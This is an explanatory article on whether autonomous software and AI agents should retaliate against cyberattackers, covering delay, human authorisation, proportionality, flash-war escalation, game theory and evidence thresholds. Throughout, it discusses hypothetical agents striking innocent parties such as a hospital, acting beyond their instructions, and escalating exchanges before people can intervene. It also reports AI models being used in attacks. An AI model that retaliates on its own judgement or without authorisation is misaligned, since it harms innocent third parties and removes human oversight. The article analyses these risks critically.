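# Delayed and authorised retaliation by autonomous AI agents

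## What counts as retaliation, and what delay and authorisation add

Retaliation is a harmful act that one party carries out against another because it believes the other has harmed it, in order to deter, punish or compel that party. An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. Armies, intelligence services and companies that defend their networks with software face the question of whether to let such a system retaliate, and increasingly so does anyone who runs a software agent with internet access. If they ever allow it, they also have to decide how long the system must wait, who has to agree, and how much harm it may do.

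The idea of automatic retaliation is older than today's AI agents. In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked US National Security Agency files, told the magazine *Wired* that the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes the passage, which describes software that would detect an attack and block it from entering the country, as programs had done for decades. MonsterMind would then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", which was new. Snowden is the source of what the public knows about the program.

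Since then the attackers have automated too. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe how China-linked groups used Anthropic's model Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025. They also describe how Anthropic held back a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser by itself. Defenders have little time to respond to attacks of this kind. The law professor Peter Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that seconds can separate an effective response from devastating damage, and concludes that machines should respond in that time. His argument supports speed in stopping an attack, but it does not obviously apply to punishing one.

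### Four responses to an attack

Suppose a defensive agent on a logistics firm's network finds that a hospital's server abroad is wiping the firm's shipping records. The agent can block the server, break into it and disable it immediately, or gather evidence and ask for approval to disable it later. The hospital may also be a victim, since somebody may have broken into its server and used it for the attack.

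Blocking the server is containment, which means stopping an attack by acting only on systems one controls. In *Active Cyber Defense*, Dorothy Denning and Bradley Strawser compare cyber defence with air defence and treat containment as the easy case. They liken it to shooting down a missile, except that nothing falls on anyone's house, because the software only deletes the hostile packets. Containment can still do harm. If the hospital orders its medicines through the logistics firm, blocking all the firm's traffic stops the orders along with the attack.

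Disabling the server while it is still wiping records is interception, which here means stopping an attack in progress by acting on something outside one's own systems. It is also a hack-back, the usual name for entering or damaging a computer outside one's own network in response to an attack. "Hack-back" describes where the act takes place, and a hack-back can serve purposes other than stopping an attack. Denning and Strawser describe one that the Georgian government used to identify a persistent spy. The government let him steal a file with spyware hidden in it, took pictures of him through his own webcam, and published them in 2012.

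Retaliation comes after the harm is done. Denning and Strawser exclude it from active defence because, they argue, it mainly harms the source of a past attack and does nothing about a current one. The legal scholar Jay Kesan draws nearly the same line in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Active self-defense strategy best deterrent against cyber-attacks*. He separates "mitigative" counterstrikes, which limit the damage to the victim, from "retributive" ones, which punish the attacker, and defends only the mitigative kind.

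The remaining response is referral, which means handing the evidence to a court or the police and leaving the decision to them. Referral can lead to forceful action. According to Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back*, Microsoft used a US court's restraining order in 2020 to disable the servers that controlled Trickbot, a large criminal malware operation. A judge with no losses to avenge had reviewed the complaint before granting the order.

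Of these responses, only retaliation can wait without letting the original harm grow. While the hospital's server is wiping records, the firm loses more of them every minute it goes without containment or interception. Minutes matter less for referral, but the activity being referred is often still going on. The Coreflood botnet, a network of more than two million hijacked computers that stole banking passwords, was seven years old when US authorities took it down in April 2011, and its victims had been increasing all that time. Retaliation starts from a loss that is already complete. The firm has lost the same records whether it disables the server on Tuesday or on Friday. Waiting may carry other risks (the attacker may try again, or conclude that the firm is harmless), but these are future and uncertain, unlike the mounting damage from a running attack.

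The same act can therefore be interception at one moment and retaliation minutes later. Disabling the hospital's server at 2.00, while the wiping is under way and nothing else can stop it, is interception. If the agent blocks the server at 2.01 and the wiping stops, disabling it at 2.02 is retaliation, even if the agent logs it as defence. Under Denning and Strawser's test, defensive harm has to be necessary to block the attack, and harm that does nothing to block it is punishment or something else. They add that hacking back is seldom necessary for purely defensive purposes, since a victim can usually drop the packets, remove the malware and repair the flaw.

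In *Thinking Through Active Defense in Cyberspace*, Kesan and Hayes argue that when thousands of hijacked machines flood a network with traffic, dropping packets may not limit the damage enough. They would allow a counterstrike when civil suits, criminal law and pure defence are all unavailable, impractical or ineffective, and when attacks can be traced reliably, which they thought was not yet possible in 2010. This is a serious case for fast action outside one's own network, but only to intercept an attack. They say explicitly that nobody should damage an attacker's system out of retaliation.

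### Delay, authorisation and proportionality

Anyone who does permit an agent to retaliate has to settle how long it waits, who agrees and how much harm it may do.

Delay is a required interval between detecting a harm and responding to it. The simplest way to set one is to bar the agent from acting for a fixed period, such as 72 hours. A fixed period is easy to audit, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. Under a standard of evidence, the agent waits until it is sure enough to act, which may be in ten seconds or never. With an approval step, it waits until somebody decides whether it may act.

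A standard of evidence for retaliation has to specify what the evidence must show. Kesan and Hayes ask whether a tracing accuracy of 85 percent would be enough to permit a counterstrike, or whether the error should first fall to 5 percent or less. For comparison, they cite an experiment on mapping the path that data takes across the internet, in which a new technique reached a median accuracy of 87 percent, against 75 percent for the standard one. But tracing identifies a machine, which may not belong to the attacker. In the hospital case, a perfect trace leads to the hospital, so an agent that required 99 percent tracing accuracy would still strike it.

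The firm needs attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack and on whose orders. Lahmann (2020), in *Hacking Back and International Law*, divides this into identifying the system, then the person operating it, then that person's link to a state. Software may identify the system in seconds, but the rest can take years. Russian military intelligence hacked the German parliament in 2015, and German authorities were announcing a case against one of the agency's officers in 2020. In Lahmann's example, which closely resembles the hospital case, a cyberattack cripples a hospital during a pandemic. The defenders could end the attack by disabling a server abroad, but they don't have time for the attribution they need. With retaliation there is time, and a delay is useful to the extent that somebody uses it for attribution.

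Authorisation comes in two forms. Under per-act approval, a named authority approves each response before it happens. Under standing authorisation, a defined class of responses is permitted in advance, and the system may then carry them out without further approval. An agent may also act with no authorisation, because nobody thought about the matter or because it went beyond its instructions. Margulies defines an autonomous system as software that chooses particular actions without specific human pre-approval, which still allows for an earlier, more general human decision. In the Coreflood operation, for example, a court allowed the authorities to replace the botnet's control servers with their own. Whenever an infected computer contacted the new server for instructions, the server sent it a stop command, and did so again after each reboot. The judge had approved these commands as a class,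 so nobody approved them individually.

That worked because the class was narrow and the command nearly harmless. A standing authorisation to "disable any server that attacks us" is riskier, because whoever signs it does not know about the hospital. Per-act approval has a person review the actual case, but it is slower. Kesan and Hayes acknowledge that a government office that acts slowly and carefully protects third parties while the victim waits. A signature also does not guarantee that anyone has thought about the decision. Margulies warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. A duty officer who has approved forty correct recommendations may spend only a few seconds on the next one.

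Proportionality limits how severe a response may be, and the measure depends on the body of law. In self-defence, as Margulies sets it out, the response must fit the goal of stopping the attacks. In the conduct of war, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts short of force by which an injured state presses another to stop its own unlawful act, and their aim should be to persuade that state to comply. If a response may do only what is needed to end an attack, no response is permitted once the attack is over. An agent that retaliates therefore needs some other limit, such as the harm suffered, and an estimate of what its own act will do. Disabling a server for a day has very different results at a hospital than at a shipping company. Denning and Strawser hold that where nobody can reasonably foresee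 the scope of the effects, the action may not be permissible at all. In the Coreflood case, the government stopped the malicious code but did not delete it, partly because it feared damaging the infected machines.

These choices combine freely, and the combination matters more than any one setting. Suppose the logistics firm gives its agent a standing authorisation with a 72-hour delay and a human veto. The agent blocks the server at once, notifies the firm's head of security and the hospital, and disables the server after three days unless the head of security cancels. Suppose instead that the firm requires the head of security to approve the act after the same three days. If the head of security is on holiday and doesn't respond, the agent disables the hospital's server under the veto design but not under the approval design. A firm could also choose a milder combination, letting its agent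 refuse all business with an attacker immediately and on its own, but leaving any decision to damage outside machines to a person.

### Striking the innocent and letting the guilty go

Retaliation can go wrong by striking the innocent or by letting the guilty go. Higher standards of evidence and longer delays make the first error rarer but generally make the second more common. A firm that retaliates only when certain will never hurt a blameless hospital but will hardly ever deter anyone.

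People who favour faster and freer responses are concerned about the second error. Aspen Digital grants that attackers may decide an attack is not worth it if they expect a counterattack to wipe their servers. Margulies worries that too strict a reading of proportionality rewards whichever state breaks the law first. Striking the innocent is the more familiar fear. Snowden told *Wired* that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. Responding to a successful false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's work, commits both errors because it harms the hospital and lets the attacker go free.

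Attackers can produce this result without a deliberate false flag. Denning and Strawser note that most cyberattacks already run through hacked machines. AI agents may make attacks even harder to trace. Csernatoni and Pawlak count more than 1.5 million agent accounts, with about 17,000 people behind them, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They conclude that authorship and accountability become much harder to trace at that scale.

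*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes both errors. It argues that if AI helps attackers hide, the threat of retaliation weakens and attacks may become more likely. It adds that victims may widen the conflict by retaliating against third parties they wrongly suspect.

### When both sides automate

The discussion so far has assumed that only one party has an agent, but the best-known worry in the literature on catastrophic risk is about adversaries that each have one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if several adversaries have policies of automatic retaliation, an accident or a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before people intervene. They call this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes.

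In a hypothetical example, one country's system malfunctions, detects an attack that never took place, and launches an instant "retaliation". The other country's system detects that strike and strikes back. The exchange continues, and the war is over by the time the people in charge work out how it started.

Only the first step in this chain is a mistake. The second country's system correctly reports an attack, since missiles or malware really are arriving from the first country. Better attribution on the second side would only confirm the decision to fire. The chain needs a pause and a person who can use it, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he judged a missile warning to be false. If each reply takes one second, there can be 3,600 in an hour, whereas a required 72-hour wait on either side would give both governments three days to talk after a single accidental strike.

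Whether an exchange dies out also depends on the size of the replies. Suppose each side answers with *k* times the harm it believes it has suffered. If both sides estimate the harm correctly, an accidental strike of size 1 draws replies of *k*, *k*², *k*³ and so on. With *k* at 0.8, the total harm, including the first strike, approaches 5 and the exchange dies out. With *k* above 1, the exchange grows until someone steps in or runs out of weapons. Replying with slightly less harm than was received is therefore a safe rule only if both sides measure the damage well. If both aim for 0.9 but overestimate their losses by a quarter, each reply does 1.125 times the harm of the last strike, and the exchange grows.

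In the story, military leaders know the danger and would prefer every country to automate less. They hand over control anyway because they fear a surprise attack too fast for people to answer and do not trust their rivals to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy: "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

The argument shows that a flash war is possible but does not estimate how likely one is. Much depends on the story's assumptions that replies are instant and devastating and that no one has built in a stop. If any of these assumptions is weakened, the spiral may die out. The Flash Crash ended quickly and the market recovered, although the paper fairly points out that deaths cannot be reversed.

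The same pattern can arise on a smaller scale without anyone intending to retaliate. Aspen Digital describes cycles in which each party launches new cyberattacks, believing it is practising active defence. In a 2025 essay, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) applied this idea to learning systems, using the example of one state that deploys an agent to attack networks and another that deploys an agent to protect them. The attacking agent may learn that more aggressive attacks are more successful, and the protecting agent may learn that active defence works better than passive defence, until the two are in a conflict spiral that neither government chose. A ban on automatic retaliation policies would not cover this case, because neither state has such a policy.

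## Game theory: deterrence, mistaken blame and feuds

A threat to retaliate deters an attacker who expects to lose more than they gain by attacking. Suppose a criminal group would gain *B* by wiping the logistics firm's records if the firm did nothing, and would lose *C* if the firm struck back. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below *B*/(*B* + *C*), a threshold that *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) derives for states. If *C* is four times *B*, the threshold is one in five, so retaliating a quarter of the time is enough to deter the group.

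Deterrence depends on the group's estimate of the chance that the firm will retaliate, and the group has reason to think that chance is low. By the time the firm could retaliate, the threat has already failed. Disabling a server won't bring the records back, and it may lead to legal trouble, repair bills and a second attack. A firm that considers only future consequences will often decide not to retaliate, and a group that foresees this will go ahead with the attack.

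In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) describes a plan to fight back if attacked as merely a statement of one's own incentives. He is more interested in threats that the people making them would rather not carry out, such as a threat to bump a car that does not give way. To make such a threat believable, they must commit themselves beforehand, so that they will have to carry it out or will lose a great deal by backing down. They can stake their reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent who earns a salary for carrying out threats and bears none of the further consequences. Schelling also advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because if the terms are vague, the threatened party knows that both sides will want to avoid the punishment when the time comes.

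### Automation as commitment

Software can do the job of the salaried agent. Under a standing authorisation with no veto, the logistics firm's system will disable the hospital's server on schedule, whatever the legal costs. Attackers who know this can't count on the firm changing its mind, and if that deters them, the system never retaliates. The best argument for automatic retaliation is that it would reduce harm if it deterred attacks in this way.

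Governments have threatened automatic retaliation. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recounts a 1959 meeting at which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically." Khrushchev's colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Some French commentators proposed a law to put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control, because a French government might not dare to use it when the Soviet reply would destroy the country. Schelling accepts the logic, provided that the other side controls its own actions and understands what will follow if it breaks the rules. He still doubts that a government which must appear responsible could rely on such displays for long.

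By the same logic, the veto design, in which a strike goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, is the stronger commitment of the two designs the logistics firm considered. It is also the more dangerous one for the hospital.

A commitment deters only people who know about it. MonsterMind, if it worked as Snowden described, was secret, so it gave attackers who had never heard of it no reason to hold back. A trigger can also go off by mistake, and then the punishment falls on someone who could not have avoided it by behaving better. Even when the right party has ignored a real threat, both sides would, as Schelling points out, like to undo the commitment just before the punishment. People can sometimes find a way out at that point, but not if nobody can call off the system.

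Schelling's compromise was to threaten a risk of war instead of certain war. A state that creates a 5 percent chance of general war, through steps that neither side fully controls, still has a 95 percent chance of avoiding it if the threat fails to deter. By the formula above, a 5 percent risk deters only if the loss is at least nineteen times the gain. Nuclear war easily meets that test, but the loss of a few servers rarely will, so a firm would need a threat that is much more likely to be carried out.

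### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly have a simpler way to deter, which is for each to treat the other as the other last treated it. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. It is perhaps the simplest form of automatic retaliation, since it responds immediately, matches the offence and stops as soon as the other player cooperates.

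Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes earn 3 points each per round forever. If each instead plays the wrong move once in a hundred times, one of them, A, defects by mistake after about fifty rounds. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, so B gets 5 points and A gets 0. They then take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each per round, until one of them makes another mistake. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting and earn 1 point each per round until another mistake starts them taking turns again.

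Mistakes push the pair towards mutual cooperation as often as towards mutual defection, so in the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Each player's average score is (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4, or 2.25 points, the same as if both tossed coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that this holds for any error rate between zero and a half. Better sensors and more careful code delay the first feud, which helps if the relationship is short, but they do not change the long-run average.

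### Forgiveness and contrition

The obvious remedy is to forgive some defections, but a player who forgives too often can be exploited. Suppose A forgives a share *g* of defections. If B defects once, it gains 2 points immediately by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round B cooperates again, but A retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, in which case B gets 0 instead of 3. B's expected loss is therefore 3(1 − *g*), which cancels the gain as long as *g* is at most a third. If B defects in every round, it averages 5*g* + (1 − *g*) points per round, which is no more than the 3 it would get by cooperating as long as *g* is at most a half. Both limits must hold, so A can forgive up to one defection in three before B gains by defecting.

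Molander published the general formula in 1985, and Nowak and Sigmund named the strategy generous tit-for-tat. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 25 percent for these payoffs, but its formula gives a third.) When two such players fall into a feud, each round has a one-in-three chance of ending it, so it lasts about three rounds. With one mistake in a hundred moves, they average about 2.97 points a round. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves more generally that when two suitably generous strategies meet, they can settle only into mutual cooperation.

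The result holds in several variants of the game. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that forgiveness also stabilises cooperation when players take turns, as the parties to a feud do. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021), which simulates players who err in 2, 10 or 30 percent of their moves, also treats forgiveness as crucial for correcting mistakes. Human players have trouble with strict reciprocity too. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that accidental harm reduced cooperation when people faced a tit-for-tat partner.

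Forgiveness has limits, because as the error rate nears one half, the other side's moves carry almost no information and constant defection becomes the best reply. Feuds can also end through a strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift". It repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 points and changes one that earned 1 or 0. After a single mistake, two such players both defect once and then both return to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. In their first simulations, generous tit-for-tat took over after strict tit-for-tat had driven out the exploiters. When they let strategies also respond to their own last move, over 90 percent of the populations that reached steady cooperation played something close to win-stay, lose-shift. But against a constant defector, the strategy cooperates every other round and earns 0 in those rounds.

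Contrite tit-for-tat makes the player who defected by mistake responsible for restoring cooperation. Each player has a standing, good or bad. A player who defects without cause falls into bad standing and recovers by cooperating, while defecting against someone in bad standing counts as punishment and leaves the punisher in good standing. Contrite players defect only when they are in good standing and the other is not. If A defects by mistake, B defects once in response while A cooperates, and both cooperate in the next round. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity is highly effective against players who have not adapted to mistakes, but that contrition restores cooperation even more quickly among players who have.

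Contrition works only if both sides agree on who was at fault. Suppose A cooperates but B's sensors record a defection. B punishes A, which goes on cooperating, so by B's record A is back in good standing. But by A's record the punishment was undeserved, so A punishes B in the next round. B counts that as a fresh offence and punishes A again. They take turns defecting, each justified by its own record, until another error happens to break the pattern. They average 2.5 points each, no better than strict tit-for-tat players in the same kind of feud. A contrite agent would do just as badly after a false flag. A generous agent does better because it forgives a third of the time, regardless of who was at fault.

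### Replies that overshoot

Every defection in the prisoner's dilemma does the same harm, but real replies differ in size, and a small excess compounds. If each side correctly perceives the harm done to it and answers with 1.2 times as much, the tenth reply does 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the original harm. At 0.8 times, the tenth reply does about a tenth of the original harm. If the sides overestimate their losses, as in the flash war, the harm can grow even if neither side wants it to. Schelling wrote of small reprisals between nuclear powers that answering in kind might let the process taper off or might make it explode.

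A long feud dies down if the product of the two sides' ratios is below 1, so one side can end it alone. Against an opponent that returns 1.2 times the harm it receives, any ratio below about 0.83 is enough. Occasional forgiveness also works. If both sides reply at 1.2 but leave a random third of blows unanswered, the expected harm of each reply is 0.8 times that of the last (two thirds of 1.2). The exchange then has less than a 2 percent chance of reaching a tenth reply, but a tenth reply would still do 6.2 times the harm of the first blow.

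Delay alone has no such effect. The tenth reply is just as large after a month of waiting as after ten seconds, unless somebody uses the month to correct the damage estimates or call a halt. The calculation also assumes that the ratio never changes. Real parties run short of weapons or become afraid, and either would make later replies smaller than calculated.

### When the victim does not know who did it

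With only two players, each knows whom to blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and can't be sure which of them struck. At most one of them gets a chance to attack, and only that one knows what it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, meaning all the available evidence, such as the servers involved and the style of the code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. One possible signal is "business as usual".

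The evidence can mislead the defender in three ways, and the paper gives a real case of each. In a false alarm, the defender reports an attack that didn't happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the activity was a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. Iran did so for more than a year while the Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges at its nuclear plant in Natanz. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The intruders were actually three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

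Payoffs in the model are measured relative to the harm of suffering retaliation, which is set at 1. Hitting the guilty party is worth *y* to the defender, a number between 0 and 1 that covers reputation, revenge and disruption of the attacker. Hitting an innocent party is worth *y* − 1, which is a loss. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability β, retaliation is worth *y* − (1 − β) on average, so it is worthwhile when β is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, for example, the defender has to be more than 75 percent sure. Since *y* is never negative, a defender who knew the culprit would always be willing to strike. This assumption sets Schelling's problem aside to isolate the problem of blame.

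An attacker strikes if it gains more from attacking than it loses from the added risk of retaliation. A party that the defender might hit anyway because of a false alarm has less to lose by attacking. Careless retaliation therefore weakens deterrence as well as hurting innocent parties.

The defender's belief about who attacked depends on the evidence and on how often each suspect tends to attack. If two suspects attack equally often and leave the same traces, each is 50 percent likely to be responsible for a given attack. If one triples its attacks, its probability rises to 75 percent and the other's falls to 25 percent. The quieter suspect now faces less retaliation for each attack, so it attacks more too. Baliga and colleagues describe this as hiding behind the more aggressive attacker, and they prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often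 as before.

The model does not predict runaway aggression. It has exactly one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Blame depends on relative rates of attack. If every suspect doubled its attacks, each would be as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation. An attacker that raised its rate by a larger proportion than the others would draw more blame than before, so it would have reason to cut back.

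According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. In the model, attackers who use false flags imitate parties that attack often and parties whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against them is especially convincing. The Olympic case fits the model but can't confirm it, since Russia may have had other reasons for imitating North Korea.

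### How better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues show that better detection can destroy deterrence. In their invented example, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. Before detection improves, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the other two thirds look Israeli. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, while another third look Israeli and the rest are unmistakably Saudi. In equilibrium, Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76 percent likely to be Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

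Now Iran improves its sensors and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. Deterrence then unravels:

1. At the old attack rates, an attack that looks Saudi is only 38 percent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for those.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer has anything to fear and attacks at every opportunity.
3. With more Saudi attacks in the mix, an attack that looks Israeli is only 62 percent likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for those too.
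4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity, and Iran never retaliates again.

The opposite change would have improved deterrence. If evidence is too weak to justify retaliation against the real attacker, the defender deters better by missing the attack, because the weak evidence only makes signals that point to others less reliable. Reducing false alarms always improves deterrence too, as does detecting more attacks without making the culprits harder to tell apart.

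Greater certainty can also lead to more attacks. In a second example, North Korea is the only suspect, and the United States gets an alarm in three quarters of attacks and in a quarter of quiet periods. North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of alarms. Analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. The United States retaliates whenever they find it. But an alarm without the snippet is now more likely to be false, so the United States retaliates after only a third of those, and North Korea attacks a third of the time. Attacks are more frequent but retaliation is more accurate, so the defender may gain or lose overall.

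Baliga and colleagues also examine a defender who can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, for example by giving commanders authority to retaliate without civilian approval. With such a commitment, every attacker attacks less, or at least no more. This supports standing authorisation, but only if the authorisation takes account of how clear the evidence is. In their example, a defender who decides case by case retaliates half the time after both strong and ambiguous signals. The best binding rule raises that to three quarters of the time after strong signals and cuts it to zero after ambiguous ones. The rule deters the attacker whenever it has only a little to gain, and with fewer real attacks, a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three economists recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin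 of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. They reject a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, because a server's location is such weak evidence of who used it.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence, but giving it a gentler one can, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use the gentle weapon where it would once have used the harsh one. This counts against mild automatic responses. But the game ends after one act of retaliation. In the overshoot calculation, where the sides keep hitting back, harsher replies turn a small exchange into a large one. In their conclusion, Baliga and colleagues raise the possibility of a longer game. If A wrongly blames C and strikes it, C may strike A in return and spread the conflict. If C can't tell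 who struck it, the conflict may stop there, so poor attribution could sometimes prevent escalation.

### Agents with copies, hijackers or no known owner

These models assume that players are separate, persist over time, choose their own attacks and suffer the consequences. States roughly fit that description, but software agents often do not.

Copying weakens the punishment because an operator who loses an agent to retaliation can start another copy from a backup, perhaps within minutes. Suppose the operator's loss from retaliation falls from four times the gain from attacking to a tenth of it. By the formula at the start of this section, the chance of retaliation needed for deterrence rises from 20 to 91 percent, and as the loss approaches zero, even near-certain retaliation fails to deter. Retaliation would have to take away something the operator can't copy, such as money, a licence or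 personal freedom. Copying also defeats strategies that rely on memory, since an agent can return under a new name with no record. If many copies attack at once, the results of the attribution model apply only if the evidence about each attack is independent, which it isn't when the agents are identical.

When an agent is hijacked, retaliation harms its owner instead of the attacker. If an intruder takes over the hospital's agent and uses it against the logistics firm, the hospital loses its server to retaliation while the intruder is unharmed, so the threat does not deter the intruder. It might still push owners to secure their agents, but only those who know of the danger and can do something about it. The firm's own automatic system adds another risk, because its trigger must be public to deter anyone, and whoever can forge the trigger can choose whom the firm attacks.

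An agent with no identifiable owner leaves the defender with nobody to threaten. *Fifty Shades of Darknet* (2026) describes anonymity networks that hide the machines from which operators send commands, and concludes that defenders must rely instead on whom the attackers target, what tools they use and when they work. AI may make these clues less reliable. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that attribution may get harder if many attackers use similar AI tools, or if AI can attack in somebody else's style. In the model's terms, the signals would overlap more, and β would less often reach the level that justifies retaliation.

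One advantage of facing a software opponent is that a defender may be able to inspect it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that defenders who capture an attacking agent, or own a similar one, could study it to learn how it would respond to a threat. Inspection could also make a defender's commitment to retaliate more believable, if attackers could verify the code that would carry it out. Both advantages disappear if the owner can update the agent without anyone noticing. And even a highly credible threat will not deter an agent that pursues its task without taking threats into account, so the threat has to reach a person who can stop the agent.

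The attribution model also leaves out the option to wait. The defender must decide from a single signal, whereas a firm that has already blocked the hospital's server can often wait for better evidence.

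## Decision theory: what waiting gains and costs

The logistics firm benefits from waiting only if it may learn something that changes its decision and can still act afterwards. Both conditions can be quantified.

### The threshold for striking

Let *p* be the probability that the hospital is guilty, meaning that its own people ordered the attack. Disabling its server brings the firm a benefit *B* if the hospital is guilty and a cost *C* if it is innocent. (*B* and *C* are the firm's stakes, not the attacker's gain and loss from the deterrence formula.) On average, disabling the server is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive only if *p* is above *C*/(*B* + *C*).

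Suppose the harm of disabling an innocent hospital's server is nine times the good of disabling a guilty hospital's server, so *B* is 1 and *C* is 9. The threshold is then 0.9. Baliga and colleagues use the same rule with *B* = *y* and *C* = 1 − *y*.

The records are already gone, so *B* can only include future benefits. The firm has already blocked the server, so a strike would not disrupt an attack, and the only remaining benefits are reputation and revenge. Both are hard to measure, and an angry firm will tend to overrate them. If *B* is really 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.97, and if it is zero, no amount of evidence justifies a strike. Some people would also object to weighing a hospital's patients against a company's reputation at all, which amounts to making *C* so large that the firm never strikes.

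### Gathering evidence one check at a time

Most cyberattacks run through hacked machines, so suppose the firm starts with only a 0.2 probability that the hospital is guilty. It then runs checks that each point to the hospital 80 percent of the time if the hospital is guilty and 20 percent of the time if it is innocent.

A probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Each result that points to the hospital multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, and each result that points away divides them by 4. After one incriminating result, the odds are 1 to 1 (a probability of 0.5). After two they are 4 to 1 (0.8), and after three they are 16 to 1 (0.94), so the firm needs three. If it struck after two, it would hit an innocent hospital one time in five.

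Real checks will sometimes disagree, so the firm also needs a rule for when to stop checking. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the standard one, the sequential probability ratio test. As *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) describes it, the tester collects observations until the accumulated evidence crosses one of two boundaries. The firm might strike once incriminating results outnumber the others by three, and drop the case once the others lead by two, which puts the probability of guilt below 0.02. Under this rule, the firm would strike 94 percent of guilty hospitals and 1.5 percent of innocent ones, and would need about 3.5 checks on average. A firm that always ran the same number of checks would need eight to do as well. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, in general, no test with error rates at least as low as Wald's needs fewer observations on average,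 a result that *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates.

The 0.9 threshold compares striking now with never striking, but the firm can also keep checking. After three incriminating results, striking is worth 0.41 on average. A fourth check has a 24 percent chance of pointing away from the hospital, in which case the probability of guilt would fall back to 0.8 and the firm would hold off. That chance of avoiding a mistake raises the average value to 0.65, so the fourth check is worth waiting for unless the loss from waiting exceeds 0.24, about a quarter of the benefit of striking a guilty hospital. If the fourth result is also incriminating, the probability of guilt rises to 0.985 and no single further check could change the decision. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) gives the general rule: stop as soon as continuing would lose more than stopping.

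### When the checks agree for one reason

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the checks go wrong independently. Suppose the firm finds that the attack came from the hospital's address, that it used a hospital administrator's password, and that the malicious code contains comments in the hospital's working language. Anyone who had broken into the administrator's computer could have produced all three findings. If they therefore count as only one check, the probability of guilt is 0.5. An agent that treats them as three independent checks would calculate 0.94 and strike.

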